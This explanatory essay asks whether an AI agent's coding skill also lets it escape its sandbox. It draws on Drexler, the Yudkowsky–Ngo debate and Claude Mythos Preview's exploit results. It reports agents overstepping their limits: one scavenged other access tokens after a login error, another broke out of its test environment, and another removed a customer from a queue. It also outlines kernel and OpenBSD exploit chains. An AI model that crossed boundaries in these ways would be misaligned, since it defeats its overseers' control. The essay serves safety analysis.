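# Does skill at coding and system administration give an AI agent the ability to act outside its assigned bounds?

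## Bounded digital tasks and the two views of what keeps an agent inside them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. A coding agent reads files, runs a command in a terminal and uses the output to choose the next one, and it may repeat this hundreds of times before it stops. Companies give such agents a lot of routine computer work, such as fixing bugs, upgrading software and maintaining servers. They usually restrict the agent to one copy of the code, on one machine or an isolated part of one, and to a list of permitted actions.

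Escaping a sandbox or breaking into someone else's machine is also computer work. If the skills that make an agent good at its permitted work also make it good at this forbidden work, its owners can't rely on it not knowing how. They have to rely on security restrictions to stop it or on the agent not trying.

### What makes a task bounded

A bounded digital task is computer work with a set goal, workspace, tools and end point. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that user and model both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money spent, data touched) and when the model must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording it as a form with fields for allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost, and requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. It compares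 this to least privilege, the computer security rule that a program or person gets only the access the job requires. The model may not hack, acquire resources or start further agents unless its instructions authorise it. It must keep to the scope even when stepping outside it seems to benefit the user.

Bounded digital tasks form an intermediate tier of trust, above answering questions and below acting freely in the world. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that ExxonMobil staff wrote for company use, puts supervised action at the third of five levels of allowed autonomy. At the second level, an agent only advises. At the third it acts, so its failures can include unwanted actions as well as bad advice, but people supervise it and can mostly undo what it did. The framework's example is a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control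 repository, where anyone can roll them back. An agent that sends control commands to a chemical process does not meet this standard of reversibility. Government advice is similar. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a cyber security agency, wrote with international partners in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". ASD tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk work and deploy them in steps.

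The tier describes what an agent is permitted to do. Zheng and colleagues use a second scale for what it is able to do, and they place "advanced AI coding agents" at level four of five, able to plan and finish open-ended work from a goal alone. So a company that limits such an agent to supervised, reversible steps is permitting less than the agent can already do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also separates autonomy from capability, since a developer can raise or lower an agent's autonomy while the model's capability stays the same.

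### A failing build in a container

Suppose a software team's build, the process that turns source code into a program a computer can run, is failing. The team gives an agent a copy of the code and a terminal inside a container, which is a closed-off compartment of a computer with its own files and programs. The agent has two hours and is told to get the build to pass without changing anything outside the project.

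Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Build-Bench*, turned work like this into a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing models. They drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub, kept the 148 that human experts could build, and gave each one to AI systems in a fresh container with very little installed. Libraries were missing, versions clashed, and many projects had requirements that nobody had written down. In one illustration, an agent building Bitcoin's software reads the error, works out that a library called libevent is missing, installs it and tries again. Much of the agents' success comes from this kind of retrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, built 37% of the projects by the strict measure when it had to write all its commands in one go, and 64% inside an agent system that fed the error messages back to it. *Dependency Fabrication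 in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites earlier research that found a wider gap, in which an agent that revised its steps after each failure set up 86% of environments, against 6% for a tool that only inspected the code.

An error often appears in a different place from its cause. According to *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025), when a team moves software to a different type of processor, failures spread across environment setup, dependencies, compilation and packaging, and through configuration files, scripts and logs. Repairing a build therefore largely means diagnosing an unfamiliar machine, and much of what an agent needs to know to do this would also be useful to an intruder.

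| What the agent must understand | Use in the build repair | Use outside the permitted workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Finding the program that hangs or crashes | Knowing what else runs on a machine, including monitoring |
| File permissions | Working out why the build cannot write to a folder | Knowing which files are open that ought to be closed |
| Package installation | Adding a missing library in the right version | Setting up software on a new machine |
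| Credentials | Logging in to the company's private package store | Logging in to systems that belong to others |
| Logs | Tracing an error back to its cause | Seeing how a system reacted and what record remains |
| Network errors | Telling a dead server from a blocked connection | Learning which machines are within reach |

Ordinary work and overstepping are most alike in the credentials row. If a build stops because the package store rejects the agent's login, the agent can report this and wait, or it can look for another login. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case of the latter adapted from the company's internal incident log. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Searching text files is among the most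 basic things a coding agent does, so the agent didn't need hacking skill to overstep.

### Technical and instructed boundaries

A boundary marks off the workspace an agent is permitted to use. A technical boundary blocks actions outside it, while an instructed boundary only forbids them. In the build example, the container is a technical boundary, and "change nothing outside the project" is an instructed one. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the operating system enforces technical boundaries, so they still work when an agent misjudges its own actions and don't depend on the agent's "good intentions".

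A technical boundary has to cover both files and network connections, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. If the boundary covered only files, an agent under an attacker's influence could still send sensitive files out. If it covered only the network, the agent could use its access to files to escape the sandbox (the isolated environment) and then reach the network anyway.

This is an immediate problem for the build repair, because the agent has to download packages and edit the project. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent warns that any setup with outgoing network access can leak what the agent can read, and that a writable project folder leaves the code open to changes. A workspace where an agent can do useful work therefore has openings by design, and the team covers them with instructions. Permission prompts combine the two, because software blocks the action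 until a person approves it. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic, and people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading closely.

### Capability, motivation and opportunity

Capability, or skill, is what a model can do when it tries, with the tools it has. Motivation is what a model tends to try to do, as judged by its conduct and reasoning, and the term is used here without any claim about feelings. Evaluators call the measured tendency "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes it from capability in the same way. The two also need to be measured differently. Success becomes more likely as skill increases, so a single rising curve describes capability. For a tendency such as risk aversion, both too much and too little lead to failure, so the right amount lies within a range. An agent with too little initiative asks about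 every missing library, while one with too much uses a colleague's login without permission.

Opportunity is the access, permissions and gaps in safeguards that let an attempt succeed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's intrinsic capabilities and propensities from extrinsic factors: where people deploy the system, what it can access, and what they authorise it to do. It bases its recommendations on the extrinsic factors because researchers still don't understand the intrinsic ones well. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, makes nearly the same division in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, using the terms means, motive and opportunity.

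An agent can overstep its bounds without hostile intent. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each fits the build example. First, an overeager agent might use a login it found to make the build pass. Second, an agent might mistakenly clear out a package store that it thinks is its own but that the whole company shares. Third, it might follow instructions that someone planted in a file it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Fourth, a misaligned agent might pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said, when its Claude 4.6 models were current, that it did not see this in practice. A related term, recklessness, means continuing with the assigned task despite signs that doing so may cause harm, without any goal beyond the task. In August 2026, ASD described an everyday case of overstepping in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting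 list to get its own user what they had asked for.

Evaluators can try to measure a model's choices separately from its skill. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model safe and harmful simulated tools, either of which will complete the task, and then puts the model under pressure. The harmful tool works for any model that calls it, so the result reflects choice and hardly depends on skill. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) told the model that its objective was to get out of its container, so that the test would measure only skill. Their test is a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle in which evaluators place a string of text (the flag) where only a successful attack can reach it. An attempt counts only if the model returns the exact string.

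Skill is easier to measure this way than conduct, because a returned flag proves that the model could do the task. Good conduct in a test may partly reflect evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion or recognition that someone is testing it. This awareness makes conduct in tests a weaker guide to conduct elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models could tell testing from real use.

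### The inseparability claim and the motivation view

According to the inseparability claim, an agent skilled at bounded digital tasks is thereby skilled at the work its boundary excludes. The strong form of this claim is that the two skills are the same. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues for the strong form in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). He writes that nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison, because "It's the same knowledge." He applies this reasoning to construction and demolition, and to models that find flaws in code to fix them. If he is right, a developer who removed a model's ability to hack would also remove its ability to fix those flaws.

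The weak form is that training one skill improves the other. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, such as whether the build passes, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This rewards reading errors closely and trying another route when one is blocked, and it would be surprising if neither habit helped a model get past a security control. But the carry-over could be large for some skills and small for others, and further training might reverse it, which the strong form rules out. A good coding model that hacked badly while trying its best would refute the strong form, but it would take evidence that more coding practice does not improve hacking skill to refute the weak form.

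Schneier's analogies are about knowledge, and I̶ would not carry them too far.

An agent's success also depends on practice in carrying out a long plan when half the steps fail, and a model could have the knowledge without that practice. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because the long training that gives doctors the skill to kill also instils a moral code.

That is the motivation view applied to people. For agents, it is the view that trust in them rests on their not trying to leave the bounds, whatever they are able to do. It contrasts with an inability argument, a case that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm in question. The inseparability claim and the motivation view are compatible, and a simple formula shows how they connect:

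P(agent acts outside its bounds) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Motivation determines the first factor, while capability and opportunity together determine the second. If the inseparability claim is true, an agent good enough to repair the build is also good at getting out of its bounds, so the team can't argue that the agent is unable to get out. The team can then rely only on the agent rarely trying or having no opportunity. The motivation view therefore follows from the inseparability claim unless the team removes the opportunity.

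Attempts to overstep have to be very rare, because even rare ones add up over many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tries to overstep in one run out of 10,000 and that half of the tries succeed. A million runs would then lead to 50 breaches.

Removing the opportunity is also harder than the formula suggests, because opportunity partly depends on skill. An unnoticed configuration mistake is an opening only for an agent able to notice it, so a container that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. When the boundary is only an instruction, no barrier enforces it, and only the agent's motivation keeps it inside, even if the inseparability claim is false. The agent that went looking for access tokens is an example. Honest mistakes are a problem for the motivation view, though, because an agent that misjudges where the boundary is will cross it without trying to.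 Anyone who holds that view also has to trust the agent to be careful, for example by checking who owns a resource before deleting it.

### Three abilities behind "acting beyond the bounds"

Acting beyond the bounds takes at least three abilities, and the inseparability claim may be true of one and false of another. The ability closest to build repair is noticing and using a gap in the boundary. For example, whoever set up the container may have given it more access than the job needed, or left a working login in a settings file. An agent that inspects its surroundings to find out why a build fails is likely to come across such gaps, and using them may require only the commands it was already using.

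Writing an exploit, which is working code that abuses a software flaw, is more specialised. If the team has set up the container correctly, the technical way out is to exploit a flaw in the isolating software, and the agent needs code that works against that exact version. Debugging practice helps with this, but few build repairs require writing exploits. Marchand and colleagues found that models used configuration mistakes far more readily than flaws that needed an exploit. That counts against the strong form of the claim, at least if it treats everything needed to act outside the boundary as a single skill. However, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released soon afterwards, saturated their benchmark, so the difference did not last long on that test.

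The remaining ability is sustaining operations outside, which means keeping access to machines for days or weeks, finding computing power to run on, and recovering when somebody shuts part of the operation down. Server administration teaches some of this, such as keeping a service running and moving it between machines, but it gives little practice against people trying to find and remove the service. Evaluators use cyber ranges to get closer to such operations than a single puzzle allows. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which they measure whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. The container tests by Marchand and colleagues had no monitoring and no need for stealth, so even a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a model could keep operating once outside.

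## The theoretical dispute: Drexler's bounded services and the Yudkowsky–Ngo debate

Theorists argued about whether such skills come together years before anyone could measure them in a coding agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought developers could build extremely capable AI from systems that each do a limited job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a system that could do a hard enough job could probably do many other things too. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, took a position between them in a long written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. They were mostly thinking about AI far beyond human level, but much of what they said also applies to an agent repairing a build in a container.

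### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, typically delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Translating a document is a service in this sense, and so is the two-hour build repair.

Drexler argues that these narrow services can add up to general intelligence because AI research is itself a set of tasks, such as designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark or testing an application, and AI can automate these like any others. Once it has, people can order a new service whenever they need one, so the collection is general even though no single system in it is. In his slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he writes that the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as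 the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

Drexler's argument that a system can be superb at one task without being a general agent starts by separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert already knows what to do. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate the two when they train a model and then release a fixed version to do the work. So a highly competent system need not keep extending its own abilities. The separation was cleaner in 2019 than it is for coding agents. The agent's underlying model stays fixed during a build repair, but the agent reads error messages and works out how an unfamiliar machine is set up, which is a kind of learning on the job.

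He also separates what a system knows from what it does. A translation system would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, and it might know them better than any person. It would still only turn one text into another and then stop. That seems right, but it means a bounded service may have a lot of knowledge that is useful for other things. If the translator is safe, it's because of what it does with that knowledge, so the example can't show that it is unable to act outside its task.

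Drexler comes closer to an inability argument when he discusses optimization, the process of improving a system for a given purpose. He says stronger optimization for one task can make a system less broadly capable, because it removes whatever that task doesn't need. A race car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Many writers on AI risk had assumed that stronger optimization makes a system more broadly capable.

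The analogy works when the unwanted ability makes a system worse at its task, as passenger seats make a race car slower. But to repair a build, an agent must understand file permissions, credentials and network errors, so optimizing it for repairs will sharpen those skills. At most, optimization would remove specialized abilities that ordinary engineering rarely uses, such as writing exploits, and only if keeping them made the agent worse at its job.

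Drexler also sets conditions for a safe service. The objective should have limits in space, time and scope, and it should penalize the system for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task. A program that scores an agent only on whether the build passes penalizes neither. An agent trained on that score alone would therefore have the job description of a bounded service but would not meet these conditions.

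Drexler acknowledges that combinations of services could form a dangerous agent, and that people might create one by accident. In his slides, he calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it is partly advice about how to build AI. If a company gives a coding agent broad access and no clear end point, and the agent then causes trouble, that is better evidence that the company ignored the advice than that the advice was wrong.

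### Bostrom's two theses about goals

The rest of Drexler's case is about goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". Writers usually cite this as a warning that a brilliant system could have a pointless or terrible goal. Drexler uses it for reassurance, because it also means that a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one document and stopping.

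Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with many different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and removing obstacles, because these usually improve their chances of getting what they want. Drexler accepts this for goals that are open-ended and reach into the indefinite future. But a service that has to return a result in a few minutes gains nothing from acquiring a data centre, and trying to acquire one would make it worse at its job. He thinks the human organizations that use the services are more likely to pursue such goals.

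The build repair shows the limit of this reassurance. An agent that has to get a build to pass within two hours has no reason to take over anything, but it does have a reason to find another login if the package store rejects its own, or to switch off a monitoring program that keeps interrupting the build. These are small cases of instrumental convergence. The deadline may strengthen the agent's reasons for such steps, because asking for permission takes time. A bounded goal therefore protects better against long campaigns than against short oversteps.

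The orthogonality thesis also supports the motivation view less than it first appears to. It concerns which combinations of skill and goals are possible, but a developer needs to know which combinations training actually produces, and how reliably. A superb coding agent that always stays within its assigned bounds could be possible and still be very hard to train.

### Gwern's objection

The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against a related proposal in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that future AI could work as a "tool", on the model of Google Maps. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool shows its answer to a person, while the agent carries out the action itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents because agents are worth more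 money and become more intelligent.

The economic argument is mostly about speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading system makes, better software can't make the system more than twice as fast. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

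Gwern's argument about intelligence is more relevant here. He points out that a system learns more when it can act and see what happens. If a developer trains a system on recordings of a robot arm moving at random, almost none of the movements will grip anything, so the system has few successes to learn from. A system that controls the arm can try its best guess, adjust it and try again. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since an agent can choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

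Coding agents seem to fit this argument well, since error messages improved results in Zhang and colleagues' build benchmark. Companies have also chosen to give their models terminals, as one would expect from Gwern's economic argument.

But Gwern's argument doesn't refute Drexler, whose model includes agents that do bounded tasks. For Gwern, an agent is a system that chooses actions and learns from the results, and a coding agent can do both entirely inside a container. The argument counters the expectation that AI would only give advice. It doesn't show that acting inside a workspace gives a system the skill or the tendency to act outside it.

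Gwern comes closest to that in a passage he quotes from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a programmer who defines success and lets the software search for a way to achieve it. The software might find a plan that begins by acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who could interrupt it. It could select this plan because the plan scores well and the programmer's definition of success didn't rule it out, even though nobody gave the software a desire for power. "The build passes" is also a definition of success that omits most of the rules. Gwern writes that he thought the danger of a tool's internal planning was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

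### Yudkowsky on problem-solving patterns

Yudkowsky and Ngo debated in online chat, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Yudkowsky answered questions rather than setting out a single proof, so readers have to piece his reasoning together.

A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and Yudkowsky expects training to find a set of overlapping patterns that work on all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. These patterns amount to a search, in which the system considers possible actions, predicts where they lead and picks the ones that lead to the result it needs. He calls this "consequentialism", a use of the word unrelated to the moral theory. Because the search doesn't depend on the subject, it also works on problems that the developer never trained the system to solve.

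Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that learns to drive red cars. Almost everything it learns also applies to blue cars, even though it may never have driven one. "When you optimize for red cars you get the blue car capability", he told Ngo. He also pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping stone handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the same brains later produced nuclear power. People have a visual cortex but no separate part of the brain for designing cars.

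For an agent in a container, a missing library corresponds to the red car and a firewall to the blue car. In both cases the agent sees that something has failed, guesses why, tests the guess and tries another way. If that general routine accounts for most of the agent's skill at repairs, it would be odd for the routine to stop working when the obstacle is a limit on its workspace, and this gives the inseparability claim a mechanism.

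Soares extended the argument by comparing a plan to a laser that has to reach a distant target in many different conditions. The laser must refocus when there is fog and change direction when there are mirrors. A person who shuts the system down disrupts the plan much as fog scatters the beam. Soares argued that people want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves, and that this exception goes against what makes the plan work. Yudkowsky called the analogy good. It matters for coding agents because a boundary is also a disturbance that people create on purpose.

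Yudkowsky's claims were about what happens by default. He accepted that someone who understood minds well enough could build a system that drives only red cars, but he doubted that anyone would work out how in time. He also thought that GPT-3 mostly combined a huge number of shallow, memorised patterns, and he suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to produce deeper ones. This makes his position harder to refute, because if a language model turns out to have narrow skills, he can say that it never learned the deeper patterns.

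He supported the idea mostly with examples, and said repeatedly that he didn't know how to convey it without giving people exercises to work through. He also appealed to coherence theorems. Suppose a planner trades five oranges for two apples, then trades the two apples for four oranges. It has lost an orange for nothing. The theorems show that a planner that never wastes resources in this way acts as if it had consistent preferences. They don't show that those preferences have to be about anything large. Discussing one such theorem, Drexler notes that a system automatically meets the conditions if it acts only once or is indifferent between all outcomes. A planner can therefore be coherent while caring only about whether a build passes in the next two hours.

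### Ngo's replies

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo reviewed Drexler's model and doubted many of its conclusions. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that arbitrarily capable AI would be very difficult to align, but they disagreed about how much useful work AI could do before it acquired the dangerous general skills.

In one reply, Ngo said that training can be narrower than human evolution was. Humans evolved by having to survive all day in a difficult world, while developers can train a model just to answer questions or run short experiments. If training never rewards long-term memory, Ngo expected the model to lack it. A system trained on experiments lasting hours or days might understand the data very well but forget after a week what it was doing. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens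 (words or pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo said that this tenfold extension didn't surprise him and that a hundredfold one would surprise him a little, though it would not have surprised Yudkowsky.

Ngo also argued that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems, a restricted domain, without having any goals in the real world. In notes he wrote later that month, he pointed out that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems much less general than people had expected. Yudkowsky conceded much of this for mathematics, but objected that an AI that only proves theorems couldn't do what he thought humanity needed, which was to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. That objection took up much of the debate, but it has no bearing on whether a coding agent can leave its container.

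The theorem-prover is a poor model for coding agents because its permitted work doesn't involve operating computer systems. A coding agent's permitted and prohibited work both involve operating computers, which makes this one of the least promising domains for keeping skills separate. Ngo's reply about training length is more convincing, because a two-hour repair is different from weeks of covert operation.

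Ngo's reply about planning without pursuing began with an AI that receives an imaginary situation and a goal, then writes down a plan. It reasons about how to reach the goal but doesn't choose its own actions to reach it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was different and called such a system "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but added that it would start producing plans for the real world if somebody described the real world to it. Soares expected some readers to object that the system would still only describe its plans, not execute them. Yudkowsky accepted that difference too, but replied that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. Developers have since supplied the equivalent of that line by giving coding agents terminals. The part of Ngo's reply that still applies is about motivation, that an agent may be able to plan a break-in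 and never choose to carry one out.

In the later notes, Ngo thought that teaching real-world tasks to an AI trained only to answer questions would be about as hard as teaching science to chimpanzees, because neither had learned to apply its intelligence that way. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, disagreed in a comment, finding it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than living in a chimp society and doing science. The gap between predicting and influencing is even smaller for coding agents, since they practise influencing a computer in every training run.

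### Where skill turns into motivation

The red-car argument is about skill. Yudkowsky said that one could ask for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. He also said that systems that learn to do sufficiently superhuman work are liable to "generalize to taking over the world". That would require the system to try as well as to be able, and the red-car argument doesn't explain why it would try. Explaining that requires a separate argument about the goals a system acquires in training.

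Ngo's vocabulary has a similar problem. He defined agency roughly as "large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes". When he says that a system could be intelligent without being very agentic, he might mean that it couldn't carry out a long plan or that it wouldn't want to. Evaluators can use a cyber range to test whether it could, but they learn little from that test about what the system would do during routine work, such as fixing a broken build.

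Drexler distinguishes skill from motivation more carefully, writing that human-like competencies do not imply human-like goals. This means only that a system's goals cannot be inferred from its skills. A bounded service may still have dangerous skills, and a reader who concludes otherwise makes the reverse mistake of inferring a system's skills from its goals.

The way developers train coding agents still links skill to motivation. Rewarding an agent for getting past failures improves its ability to find another route, but also strengthens its tendency to look for one. A missing library and a refused login both appear as error messages, and an agent that has learned to treat every error as something to get around will treat the refusal that way too. It doesn't need a new goal to do this. Because persistence is part of both the agent's skill and its motivation, the laser analogy is more convincing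 for coding agents than the red car analogy.

Developers can train against this by rewarding an agent that stops and asks when it meets a refusal. Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether such training would have a lasting effect. Ngo thought that training on enough data that rewarded obedience might produce a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things that used to correlate with doing so. By the same reasoning, an agent punished for crossing boundaries might learn to respect them, or only to avoid crossing them when someone is likely to notice.

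Yudkowsky and Soares have since tied effectiveness to motivation more directly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that as developers train AIs to be more effective, "they tend to get more driven". Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is good evidence that a model will leave its workspace to finish a job, but weak evidence that it has a goal beyond the job, since fixing the tests helped it carry on with the task.

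Four years after his report, Drexler wrote that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He has also said that he doesn't mean to dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a later reply to this line of work, quotes him as saying their importance is "assumed, not debated".

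### What each side predicts about coding agents

In the debate, Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at programming and many other white-collar jobs while still far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky ranked writing AI code among the most dangerous kinds of work an AI could do, more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. The table extends their arguments, and Drexler's, to cases that evaluators can check.

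| What evaluators can observe | Prediction from Yudkowsky's argument | Prediction from Drexler's and Ngo's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill in a model trained heavily on coding but not on security tasks | It rises closely with coding skill | It lags behind, most of all in specialised work such as writing exploits |
| Attempts to remove hacking skill from a coding model | They damage its coding, or the skill soon comes back | They work at a modest cost to its coding |
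| Operations much longer than the tasks used in training | The agent stays on course, perhaps even at a hundred times the length | The agent loses track somewhere beyond ten times the length |
| What an agent does when a boundary blocks its task | More skilled agents go around it more often, unless developers find a way to prevent this | It depends on training, so equally skilled agents can behave very differently |

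The top row is hard to test. Coding and hacking skill could rise together because a developer used more data and computing power, which improves both. A model that never practised security tasks will also have learned about them from the manuals, forum posts and published exploits in its training text. Claude Opus 5, a coding model that Anthropic did not train on security tasks, comes close to the right experiment but has the same problem. The most telling result would be a large gap between the two skills. If a model could finish days of difficult engineering work but failed, while trying its best, to get out of a badly configured container, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's argument.

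The bottom row bears on the motivation view. If agents overstep more with every gain in skill, whatever developers do in training, skill and motivation are not independent in practice, even if Bostrom is right that they could be. If a newer, more skilled model oversteps much less often than its predecessor, effectiveness doesn't have to make an agent harder to contain, though evaluators would need to check that the newer model isn't just better at recognising tests.

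## Claude Mythos Preview: did hacking skill come from coding skill?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to put on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the model's hacking skill as the main reason. Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme limited access to organisations that maintain important software, which could use the model only for security work.

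Anthropic also said that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill came from getting better at coding and reasoning. If so, the inseparability claim holds for a real product. But if the skill came from practising attacks, a developer could leave that practice out.

### How the model finds and exploits flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a method that closely resembles the build repair. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, started Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, and told it in about a paragraph to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code when that helped.

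One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers on the internet send data in numbered pieces, and the receiving machine can report which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported stretch was in the valid range but not the start, which did no harm by itself. Mythos Preview noticed that the code would crash if a single report both removed the only gap from the list and added a new one. For that to happen, the code had to treat the start of the stretch as both below one number and above a higher one. It would do so if the start was about two billion away from those numbers, because its method of comparing numbers fails at that distance. An attacker could choose such a start and crash any OpenBSD machine that answers internet connections.

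This is careful code review, and a maintainer trying to explain a crash would reason the same way. Taking control of a machine requires more. In one test on Linux, the model started from public records of flaws that developers had already fixed and wrote an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of an unpatched machine. One flaw let it read protected memory. Another made the kernel, the core of the operating system, keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. The model filled that piece with its own data, which directed the kernel to a forged block of bytes. The part of the kernel that schedules network traffic read the block as a queue, and the part that manages permissions read the same bytes as the record of a user with full privileges. Sending one network packet then installed the forged permissions. The work took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

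Repairing a build doesn't require making one block of bytes pass for two different things. Carlini and colleagues still call exploit writing mostly mechanical, because it chains together techniques that security researchers already understand well. The model probably learned some of these techniques from its training text, since it referred to published walkthroughs in a few tests on known kernel flaws. But it did more than repeat what it had read. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually reliable exploit that the model wrote for V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A security researcher who helped build the test had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex.

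Even this model couldn't exploit every flaw it found. It found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, software that cloud companies rely on to keep their customers' machines apart, but it couldn't produce a working exploit.

### Gains in coding and in exploitation

Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, so comparing the two shows how much coding and hacking skill changed from one model to the next. The ExploitGym figures below come from Cheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card and Carlini and colleagues.

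| Test | What the model has to do | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real problems in software projects | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder problems that involve several files | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 65.4% | 82% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |
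| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 15 successes | 157 successes |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |

On CyberGym, the model's hacking skill did not improve more than its coding skill. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems it failed to fix fell by about two thirds, while its failures on CyberGym fell by about half. Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score up to 74%, which makes that drop only about a third. The change was much larger in the last two rows, where the model had to write a working exploit.

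The size of the improvement on Firefox depends a lot on whether one counts successes or the different flaws used. In the formal version of the test, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser, with five attempts at each group. To succeed, the model had to copy a secret file, which JavaScript in a web page can't normally do. Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Nearly every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. Across this test and a variant without those two flaws, Mythos Preview could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use one, unreliably. That is still a big improvement, but a much smaller one than going from two successes to 181.

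Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better once the two flaws were gone. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet 4.6 had correctly identified them as the most promising, failed to exploit them, and never moved on to easier ones. If that's right, the model could judge which flaws mattered but lacked the skill to exploit them.

Opus 4.6 is evidence against the strong form of the inseparability claim, which holds that coding and hacking are the same skill. It fixed four out of five problems on SWE-bench Verified. It also found 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and all of them were real. Yet in Anthropic's internal tests it almost never managed to write an exploit on its own. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. So, at least in early 2026, a model could be very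 good at programming and finding flaws but poor at writing exploits.

### Outside checks on the size of the jump

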